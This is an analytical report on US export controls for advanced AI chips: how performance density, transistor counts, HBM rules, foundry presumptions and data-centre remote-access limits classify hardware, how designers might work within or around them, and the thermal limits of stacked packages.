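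The extra silicon would cost less than one might expect because, in the yield formula used by Graening and colleagues, blank silicon takes up wafer space without making the circuits less likely to work. With their figures for a 3-nanometre process and the same α of 2 as before, the 242 mm² of circuits yields about 49 per cent with or without a blank border. Each working chip then uses about 1,610 mm² of wafer with the border and 490 mm² without it. If a 300 mm wafer costs $17,000, an assumed price, the border adds about $270 per chip.

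Filling the extra space with circuits that all have to work would be much more expensive, because the yield would fall to about 17 per cent. Each working chip would use about 4,500 mm² of wafer and cost roughly $970 more than the small version. Yields are better on mature processes. In *Chiplet-Gym*, designed around a 14-nanometre process, yield falls below 75 per cent only above 400 mm², and the program caps its chiplets at that size. Designers are usually advised to keep chiplets small to reduce costs, but the density limit gives them a reason to make chiplets larger.

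AI accelerators sell for thousands of dollars, so $270 of silicon wouldn't deter many designers. The loss of output might deter them, because each padded chip uses more than three times as much wafer, and a company with a fixed supply of advanced wafers would make fewer than a third as many chips. The padded chip would also still be in 3A090.b, where BIS can refuse the notification and ask for a licence application.

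To fall outside 3A090, the same chip would need more than about 2,940 mm² of logic, spread over at least four dies. That is twelve times the area its circuits would take up at the H100's density. It would be much easier to supply the same performance with two chips, each with a TPP of 2,350, which stay outside 3A090 at about 735 mm² apiece. Together they use half as much silicon as the single chip, and they don't require joining several large dies in one package.

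The padded package might still be faster, since links within a package are usually faster than links between packages. But 3A090 no longer limits interconnect bandwidth, so the designer can give the two smaller chips fast links as well. The main risk is that BIS might add the two chips together if they shared a circuit board, as CSET's account of the rules suggests.

Adding useful circuits is a better way to lower a chip's performance density than adding blank silicon, and stacking makes them easier to add. One computing die from the MI325X, measured alone, has a TPP of about 2,610 and a density of about 23, which puts it in 3A090.a. Stacked on one of AMD's 370 mm² base dies, it would have about 485 mm² of countable logic and a density of about 5.4, low enough for 3A090.b. The base die supplies cache and connections that the processor can use, and because it lies underneath, the package is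 little larger than the base die. A rule that counted only the stack's footprint would give a density of about 7.1 and keep the chip in 3A090.a.

Blank space on a logic die should count toward the chip's area, but a separate slab of blank silicon probably wouldn't, because BIS counts only logic dies. BIS could also restrict a particular product by notifying its maker that it needs a licence, as the government did with the H20. Mondaq described a "gray zone" in the 2023 rules for chips that are below the density limit but defeat its purpose, and such chips could face new restrictions.

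### How much performance can a compliant chip recover?

Padding changes how the rules classify a chip without making it faster. A designer can also look for the best chip within the limits. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified which features of a chip the US rules constrain, then searched a wide range of compliant designs for those that run large language models fastest, looking only at inference.

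The optimised designs processed prompts 4 per cent faster and generated answers 27 per cent faster than a restricted baseline chip. The difference fits the pattern of the H20. Memory speed matters most for generating answers, and a designer can increase it without raising TPP. The results don't show how much a similar redesign would help with training.

The search also shows that designs with the same theoretical computing power (TPP) can run a language model at very different speeds. When Ning and Wentzlaff combined the existing measures with limits on a chip's architecture, the spread in performance was 42.4 times narrower than with TPP alone in the best case they report. A regulator who knew more about a chip's design could therefore predict its usefulness far better than one who knew only its TPP.

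Ning and Wentzlaff list higher manufacturing costs as a side effect of the rules. In *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, a talk at the Swiss university EPFL, Ning (2025) argued that the current policies make chips more expensive to produce and conflict with how engineers normally design them. The density limit is an obvious possible cause, since engineers usually try to fit more performance into less silicon and the limit gives them a reason to do the opposite.

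An alternative is to write the rules around architectural features. Regulators could specify a type of chip that runs games well but is inherently poor at AI, and exempt it. They would no longer need to consider how a company markets its products, and the L4 and the RTX 4070, which share a die, would presumably get the same treatment.

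## How do the rules stop a controlled chip being assembled from uncontrolled parts?

TPP and performance density describe a finished chip, but a foundry often ships only wafers or bare dies. The customer decides how many dies and how much memory go into each package, and often hires an OSAT, a firm that packages and tests other companies' chips, to do the work. The foundry may therefore have to rely on the customer's description of the finished chip.

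A foundry can also misjudge the die itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that contracts can bar foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and that the file is a poor guide to performance. A dishonest customer can order a powerful AI processor and describe it as a slower chip.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese electronics company Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the Bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the United States added Sophgo to its Entity List, which names companies that exporters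 need a licence to supply with certain goods.

Estimates of the number of dies come from outside TSMC. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that government officials put the number at more than two million. A month later Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that the chips had probably ended up with Huawei.

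Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two of these dies in one package with eight HBM stacks. It performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. Two million dies would be enough for a million packages. Allen's industry sources told him that about three quarters of the packages worked after assembly, which would leave 750,000 processors. Their combined peak speed would equal that of about 590,000 Nvidia H100s.

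Each die in Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 6,200, half the chip's total. That exceeds the limit of 4,800, so the rules covered each die even before Huawei paired them. A foundry that fails to recognise such a die would be even less likely to recognise a smaller one that exceeds the limit only when combined with others.

In 2023, the Bureau told foundries to watch for one warning sign, a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025, it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

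### What a foundry has to assume

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or OSAT that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter of the two processor categories, and that its designer intended it for data centres. Advanced chips are those made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The data-centre presumption removes the exemption that gaming and other consumer chips normally have when their TPP is below 4,800.

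The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so a distributor that resells finished chips still classifies them by TPP and density. In a February 2025 correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips covered by the presumption needed a licence for every destination, while other 3A090.a chips needed one only for listed groups of countries.

Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or OSAT could overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

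- A designer that BIS trusts states the chip's TPP and density, and the figures put it outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has few enough transistors.
- An OSAT on an approved list packages the die and makes the same attestation.

The designers that BIS trusts are either "approved" or "authorised". BIS vets approved designers individually, and its first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and the Taiwanese phone-chip designer MediaTek. A company based in China, or with its ultimate parent there, cannot join, because BIS thinks it could come under pressure to give a foundry false information.

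Authorised designers skip the vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, A:1 and A:5, and have no parent company in an arms-embargoed country. They must also agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. The reports list the products and quantities and include a questionnaire on signs of a front company, such as a buyer who seems to be overpaying or a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

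BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer could hold it only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the start date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. A designer that applied on that day would keep its status until 29 June 2027.

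The first list of approved OSATs had 24 names. It included specialists such as Amkor and ASE as well as chipmakers that do their own packaging, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

### Counting transistors instead of operations

BIS chose the manufacturing process and the number of transistors because companies in the supply chain can check both. A foundry knows which process it used and can estimate the number of transistors on each die. Whoever packages the chip knows how many dies it contains.

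The rule calls the result the "aggregated approximated transistor count":

$$N = \sum_i \rho_i A_i$$

The rules estimate a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into each mm², then adding the results. Memory dies and older planar logic are left out. Because the total includes every advanced logic die in the final package, splitting a processor into chiplets doesn't help avoid the controls. A 300 mm² die made on TSMC's first 7-nanometre process counts as about 27 billion transistors, and two of them in one package count as about 55 billion.

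The package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. Read literally, it means a 33-billion-transistor package without HBM would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029, which looks like a drafting mistake.

The table converts the limits into silicon area, using approximate densities for three TSMC processes.

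| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion (mm²) | Area at 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,030 | 1,380 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 | 440 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 220 | 290 |

At 16 nanometres, even the largest die that a standard exposure can make, 858 mm², has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A 7-nanometre die as fast as one of Huawei's would almost certainly have more. Nvidia's A100, which has a lower TPP than one of Huawei's dies, needed 826 mm² of 7-nanometre silicon.

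These estimates run high because no real chip packs transistors at full density everywhere. This method gives the A100 about 75 billion transistors, while Nvidia puts the actual number at 54 billion. An overestimate is safe for BIS, since a die that passes on the high figure would also pass on the true one. For borderline cases, the foundry or OSAT may instead use standard design tools to estimate the number from the chip's layout file. That requires access to the kind of design file that BIS itself says contracts may stop a foundry from analysing.

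The Bureau considers it "very unlikely" that a package below the 30-billion-transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's H100 gives some reason to doubt this. It has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824, so a chip with three eighths of its circuits would have 30 billion transistors and a TPP of about 5,900. With slightly fewer transistors, that chip would pass on a layout-file estimate and still be well over the 4,800 TPP threshold in 3A090.a. It would fail under the cruder, area-based method, but a chip with just under 220 mm² of the same circuits would pass. That smaller chip would have a TPP of only about 4,200, but the H100's density of 19.4 TPP per mm² would still make it a 3A090.a chip.

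The higher limits for packages without HBM allow more chips through. Nvidia's L4, which is in 3A090.a, uses ordinary graphics memory and has about 36 billion transistors. From 2029, a similar chip's actual transistor count would be below the limit.

Passing the test removes the presumption but doesn't change the chip's category. A foundry that knows that the chip's TPP and density put it in 3A090.a must still follow that category's rules. The test mainly limits how much a customer can gain by lying to a foundry that doesn't know the chip's true category.

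### Memory as a second checkpoint

Huawei needs eight HBM stacks to finish each Ascend 910C, so it cannot make the chip from stockpiled dies alone. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the control list that December, as 3A090.c. Exporters need a licence to send HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per mm² to Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. A licence exception covers some sales.

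Memory bandwidth density is bandwidth divided by the footprint of the memory stack or its package. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 121 mm², for a density of 6.8 GB/s per mm². A GDDR6 chip, used on graphics cards, moves 64 gigabytes per second in a 168 mm² package, for a density of about 0.4. The limit easily separates the two. It applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by slightly changing the design and renaming it.

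The measure takes no account of capacity, so a taller stack that stores more data behind the same connections has the same density.

If the stack is inside a package, the exporter divides the stack's bandwidth by the area of the package. The HBM3 stack would fall below the limit in a package larger than about 410 mm², or roughly 20 mm on each side. Package material costs far less than finished silicon, so enlarging the package would be cheaper than enlarging a logic die. The buyer would still have to remove the stack or accept longer wiring than HBM is designed for.

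3A090.c does not cover HBM packaged with a processor if processing is the package's "dominant function". The TPP and density limits apply to the package instead. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China in early 2025, even though its HBM stacks would have needed a licence if sold separately. 3A090.c still covers HBM attached to a control die that only manages the memory.

The exemption sets no minimum for how much processing the package must do. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that HBM was reaching Huawei in packages with a very cheap logic die, joined by solder weak enough that the memory could be removed later. BIS could argue that processing is not the dominant function of such a package, but an inspector would have to examine the package closely to tell.

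China could also make its own HBM. To slow this, the January 2025 rule widened the definition of advanced memory, which determines which Chinese memory factories face equipment restrictions. The definition now includes any DRAM (the type of memory in an HBM stack) with more than 3,000 vertical connections per die or a capacity above 0.20 gigabits per mm². A stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint, so eight layers of 0.03 gigabits per mm² come to 0.24 and exceed the limit. Stacking old memory dies can therefore make them count as advanced, whereas stacking identical logic dies doesn't change their performance density.

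### What changed on 19 November 2026

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption but removed some of the ways to overcome it. According to the National Law Review (2026), foundries and OSATs can no longer rely on where a chip is packaged and how many transistors it has if its designer comes from a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China, or from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer itself now generally has to be approved or authorised.

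The test applies separately to the designer's location and to the headquarters of its ultimate parent. A design office in Germany fails if its parent is Chinese, and an office in Malaysia fails even if its parent is German. BIS says the change gives the US government oversight of companies that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption before | From 19 November 2026 |
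|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | Its own figures, or the transistor count | The same |
| Authorised, for example in Taiwan | Its own figures, or the transistor count | The same while the status lasts |
| Based in Malaysia, not approved | The transistor count | None until BIS approves it |
| Based in China or with a Chinese parent | The transistor count | None |

The 2025 rule bars a Chinese designer from both kinds of trusted status, so the designer cannot overcome the presumption. Its foundry must apply for a licence even for a small chip with no HBM.

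The rule also requires a licence for any destination when a foundry or OSAT ships a 3A090.a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS probably needed this because the same rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had required a licence worldwide for 3A090.a chips. Without a replacement, a shipment to a packaging firm in Taiwan, for example, might not have needed a licence. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered in Israel can't be authorised, so those that BIS hasn't approved face immediate disruption.

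Foundries reportedly reacted within days. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including phone chips, while they applied for licences. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, describes a broader pause in which TSMC held several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and that Tom's Hardware didn't say how many shipments were on hold or for how long.

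The assumption about 16-nanometre and 14-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. It had attracted less attention because a phone chip usually had few enough transistors to pass. The article also says that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM can no longer avoid the assumption. This is right for designers in the affected countries. For other designers, the claim may come from a badly worded paragraph in the 2025 text, under which foundries must presume that a chip is controlled if its package is *below* the transistor limits. The Bureau's explanation of that paragraph says "exceeding", which is the only reading that fits the rest of the rule. The February 2025 correction repeated the faulty wording.

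### Is the wider net worth its cost?

BIS has evidence that companies lie to foundries. It reported in January 2025 that it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and the Sophgo dies suggest how large a single failure can be. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, says the November change was meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies in third countries. An honest OSAT gives little protection against this, because it can accurately attest to a package's transistor count without knowing who is behind the order.

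Chinese AI companies are also among the foundries' customers. According to Exame, the Financial Times named Baidu's AI-chip unit, Kunlun, as a customer of Samsung. That means the government had reason to want to review such orders, though it doesn't show that Kunlun's chips broke any limit. A transistor limit is a weak substitute for such a review because it can admit a chip with a TPP above 4,800.

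The burden of the rule falls largely on chips that nobody suspects of being AI accelerators. Manufacturers have used 16-nanometre and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years, and Tom's Hardware lists phones, televisions and cars among the products affected. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule would delay shipments to many designers worldwide and hurt start-ups in several Asian countries. The Electronic Times article reports concern for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging companies, several of which had won places on the approved OSAT list. An approved packager's attestation no longer removes the need for a licence if the customer has a Chinese parent company.

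How much this matters depends on how quickly BIS issues licences. The Financial Times reported that officials were expected to approve licences for consumer processors, but that the process could cause substantial delays. BIS had estimated that the January 2025 rule would add 375 licence applications a year, but it made that estimate when most phone chips could still avoid a licence application.

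BIS might have caught fewer harmless chips if it had kept the packaging routes for Chinese designers, with a lower limit of 24 billion transistors and a ban on HBM. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a TPP of 4,800 takes about 24 billion transistors, so an H100-style chip with a higher TPP could not have passed. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a Chinese-designed phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, could still have passed on its actual transistor count, because it has 19 billion transistors and no HBM.

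Some controlled chips would still get through. A chip with H100-style circuits needs only about 8 billion transistors, fewer than a high-end phone processor has, to reach a TPP of 1,600, the minimum at which the density limits apply. A designer could also devote more of a chip to matrix arithmetic than Nvidia does and get more TPP from the same number of transistors. But without HBM these chips would have slow memory relative to their processing speed, and a buyer would need several of them to replace one H100. To catch such chips, BIS chose instead to review every advanced chip from a Chinese designer. The lower limit would have been the better choice if the main worry were large accelerators, but it would do little to stop a shell company from ordering hundreds of thousands of small chips.

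## How are limits set for clusters, data centres and training runs?

Limits on individual chips don't affect customers who rent computing power instead of buying hardware. As the United States tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). Companies built data centres there to sell computing time to Chinese customers who could not buy the chips themselves.

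This appeared to be legal. In January 2009 BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November 2026 rule restricts these rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

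The limit applies to the computing power that these companies use, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence. It's less clear whether BIS adds up the computing power used by different customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would have a combined 12.7 million TPP. In the preamble, BIS refers to access for "companies" in one passage and for "an entity" in another.

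BIS also claims that a 2023 control already covered some rentals. Holland & Knight report that, on BIS's reading, suppliers needed a licence if a company from a listed country had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company renting 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s would meet that test, though those 60 chips total less than 1 million TPP. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

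Neither control covers data centres in the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so the wording of the new rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

It takes about 758 H100s to reach the limit. The National Law Review puts the number for Nvidia's newer chips at 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Nvidia also sells the B200 in racks of 72, so a customer could use four full racks without passing the limit, but not five.

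Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Meta reported that training the largest model in its Llama 3 family ran at 38 to 43 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At 40 per cent, the time needed to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act is

$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 7.5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 386\ \text{days}$$

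Training with 8-bit numbers would halve this to about 193 days at the same utilisation.

These times are for H100s. A cluster of 222 B300s has the same aggregate TPP but would be slower at 16 bits, because the B300's TPP of 54,000 comes from its 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, a B300 is only about as fast as a B200, so the cluster would perform about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and take about 580 days. The H100s would finish a 16-bit run six months sooner, although the two clusters count as equal under the rule.

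The limit is low compared with earlier US rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Based on the power figures in Sastry and colleagues, 10 megawatts is enough for about 8,000 H100s before cooling and networking, roughly ten times the new limit. WilmerHale expects the new threshold to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's would have (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

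But the limit is on speed, with no period of time specified. A Chinese company could use 750 H100s for a whole year without exceeding it, and on the assumptions above would perform about 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If it rented 10,000 H100s for one day, it would perform about 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, less than a twentieth as many, yet the supplier would need a licence. A speed limit makes sense if the worry is a large run that finishes quickly. An exporter can also check it at the time of sale, when nobody knows how long the customer will stay.

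### Linked data centres

An operator could try to stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several sites. The rule therefore adds up the computing power a customer can access across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". For example, three sites that each provide a Chinese company with 300 H100s have 4.7 million TPP each and 14.2 million in total. If the sites were linked, the total would exceed the limit and a supplier would need a licence.

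The revoked US order of October 2023 instead applied its limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second only to machines in one data centre. A shared location was easier to check than whether sites work "as a unified whole", but an operator could have avoided the limit by using two buildings.

The order also didn't specify a bit length. Reaching 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, about half that at 8 bits, or about 11,000 B200s at 4 bits. A limit in TPP avoids most of this problem. If the old cluster limit is taken to mean 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 billion TPP, which is 133 times the new data-centre limit.

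A customer could also rent 300 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. Those sites probably don't count as linked, since the operators share nothing. The slow connections between sites would seriously hinder training but would hardly affect answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model. BIS says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, but the test for linked sites suits training better.

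### Limits on training runs

Laws that apply to AI developers usually count the operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, and so does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A cluster at the 12 million TPP limit would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 16 bits.

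These totals include more than the first long training run. California also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's law also mentions the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Otherwise a developer could stay below the limit by dividing one training programme into stages.

For a standard dense model, engineers estimate the total as six operations per weight for each token of training text. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

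$$C \approx 6 \times 405 \times 10^{9} \times 15.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The estimated training compute for Meta's model is above the EU's limit and below California's. The estimate doesn't depend on the hardware, so it would be the same whether Meta had used single-die chips, chiplets or stacks. Better packaging might shorten the run by keeping the processors supplied with data, but the model would still need the same number of operations.

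The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also allow developers to estimate the total from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and the average utilisation. A developer who counts packages but uses the speed of one die will get half the correct figure for a B200 cluster. Developers can use either dies or packages, as long as the count and the speed refer to the same unit.

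### Which of these limits depend on packaging?

Aggregate TPP also stays the same whether a package counts as one circuit or several. Under the licence application instructions in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the export rules, applicants add up the TPP of each integrated circuit. A B200 adds 36,000 whether BIS treats it as one circuit or as two with 18,000 each.

Packaging still affects which chips the data-centre rule covers. A data centre with 2,500 A100s has 12.5 million TPP, and so does one with 10,000 separately packaged quarters of an A100. But the quarters are too slow to fall under 3A090, so this rule would let a supplier send all 10,000 without a licence. The H20, an existing chip, also falls outside 3A090, and 10,000 of them have almost 24 million TPP.

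In a data centre that mixes controlled and uncontrolled chips, aggregate TPP depends on what is counted. The National Law Review describes it as the total for all the chips in a group, while WilmerHale describes it as the total for the advanced chips and listed equipment. The narrower definition has a precedent in a data-centre authorisation that the November rule removed. That authorisation let some companies place no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside certain countries, and CustomsMobile's copy of the text counts only chips that reach 3A090.a. The new rule also lets BIS close particular gaps with individual notices, like the one Nvidia received for the H20.

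### The trouble with counting GPUs

Governments and campaigners often express limits as a number of chips, which is easy to understand and easy for an inspector to check. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year. A year's imports would have a combined TPP of 7.9 billion if the chips were H100s and 18 billion if they were B200s.

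Most of that increase comes from packaging. Each of the B200's two dies has a TPP only 14 per cent higher than that of the H100's single die. If a quota were counted in packages, the compute it allowed would grow again with the next product that holds more dies.

Counting dies instead of packages would create other problems, and Nvidia has switched between the two methods. In March 2025 it announced a rack called Vera Rubin NVL144, with 72 packages of two computing dies each. By January 2026 it was calling the same rack Vera Rubin NVL72. Under a limit of 1,000 GPUs, an owner could have 13 full racks if "GPU" meant the package but only six if it meant the die.

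The table shows how many packages of four real products would fit under different versions of a 1,000-GPU limit. The last column measures each product against the H100 by TPP.

| Product | Computing dies per package | Limit counts packages | Limit counts computing dies | Limit is 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 439 |
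| AMD MI325X | 8 | 1,000 | 125 | 756 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | about 1,270 |

A limit on dies would restrict AMD's customers much more than H100 owners. AMD's customers could have 125 packages, with a combined TPP of 2.6 million, while H100 owners could have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The same limit would count one of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors as a single die.

Some proposals for international agreements use H100-equivalents to avoid this. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster small enough to escape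 monitoring could not quickly reach the training limit, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak would take five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The cluster limit equals about 253,000 TPP, so one rack of 72 B200s would exceed it tenfold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested a threshold of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That is close to a limit on speed, but the limit depends on which chip is the reference. Nvidia's H200 and B200 both reached customers in 2024. Eight H200s have a TPP of about 127,000, and eight B200s have 288,000.

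A limit in H100-equivalents also has to state how chips are compared. A B300 is worth 2.3 H100s by 16-bit speed and 3.4 by TPP. Neither measure counts memory bandwidth, which is the H20's main strength. By TPP, an owner could have 106 H20s under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, with about eight times the combined memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. If negotiators wanted to restrict running models as well as training them, they would need a second limit.

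### Knowing the customers, the links and the use

An exporter can work out a chip's TPP before it leaves the factory, but the figure for a data centre depends on who rents the chips, which can change from week to week. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the need for a licence "turns on the end customer". To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, an exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead.

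The direct customer may also be working for someone else. The rule covers a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or that supplies the Chinese company with a finished model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres' existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. It is also unclear how much of the Singaporean company's computing power should count towards the 12 million if only a tenth of its business is with China.

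The rule exempts computing power that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The same chips can run both exempt and excluded systems, so the exporter has to rely on reports from the data centre and its customers, or on some way of monitoring the work.

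If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips don't move and the operator had no part in importing them. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the term to cover anything above 12 million TPP.

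WilmerHale conclude that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. The law behind the export rules covers goods, software and technology. BIS had supported a bill to extend it to cloud services, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it. BIS's authority is clearer when a company ships new chips to a data centre, which BIS has long regulated as an export, than when the chips are already in place and only the customer changes.

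## How much heat can be removed from a stacked package?

Stacking two identical dies doesn't change a package's performance density under the US rules, because BIS counts the silicon on every level. But nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the stack has the footprint of a single die, so twice as much heat has to leave through the same area. If the cooling can't remove that heat fast enough, the chips have to slow down, so a stack that is legal to sell may still be unable to run at full speed.

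### From watts to degrees

On its way out of a package, heat passes through the silicon, a soft filling called the thermal interface material, usually a copper lid, and then a metal heat sink or cold plate in contact with the coolant. The temperature drop across each layer equals the heat flux times the layer's thickness, t, divided by its conductivity, k. The last step, from metal to coolant, depends on a heat transfer coefficient, h, which rises when the coolant flows faster or touches more surface. Adding up the steps gives the temperature of the transistors, which engineers call the junction temperature:

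$$T_j = T_c + qR, \qquad R = \sum_i \frac{t_i}{k_i} + \frac{1}{h}$$

Here T<sub>c</sub> is the coolant temperature, q is the heat flux and R is the thermal resistance per area. If R is 0.5, the junction gets half a degree hotter for every extra watt per square centimetre.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W, and its die covers 814 mm². If all the heat left through the die, the flux would be about 86 W/cm². The actual flux is lower because the 700 W includes the memory. Assuming the memory and other parts use 100 W, the die's flux would be about 74 W/cm². At 86 W/cm², with water at 40°C and an assumed thermal resistance R of 0.5°C·cm²/W, the junction would reach 40 + 86 × 0.5 = 83°C.

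The formula treats the heat flux as equal in every layer, but a copper lid spreads heat over a larger area. *Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems* (Ray, Karfakis and colleagues) simulates a 400 W processor modelled on the A100. The GPU die produces 370 W, or about 45 W/cm², but the flux at the top of the 1,500 mm² package is 27 W/cm². The simulation assumes coolant at 45°C and a drop of 38°C between the package surface and the coolant.

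The thermal interface material in this model is 100 micrometres thick and adds about 9°C, by the formula above. That puts the transistors at roughly 92°C, not counting the rise across the silicon and the copper, which is close to the 95°C at which the simulated GPU slows down. A material ten times as conductive would add about 1°C instead. In the simulated 3D packages, this change made language models run up to 6.8 per cent faster, and a better external cooler made them run up to 12.5 per cent faster. Improving the epoxy between the dies made no measurable difference.

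### A second die in the same footprint

Suppose a manufacturer stacks a second H100-sized logic die on the first and runs both at full power. The flux leaving the stack is now 172 W/cm². Heat from the lower die also has to cross the bonding layer and the upper die, so the lower die's temperature is

$$T_{\text{lower}} = T_c + 2qR + q\,(R_{\text{bond}} + R_{\text{die}})$$

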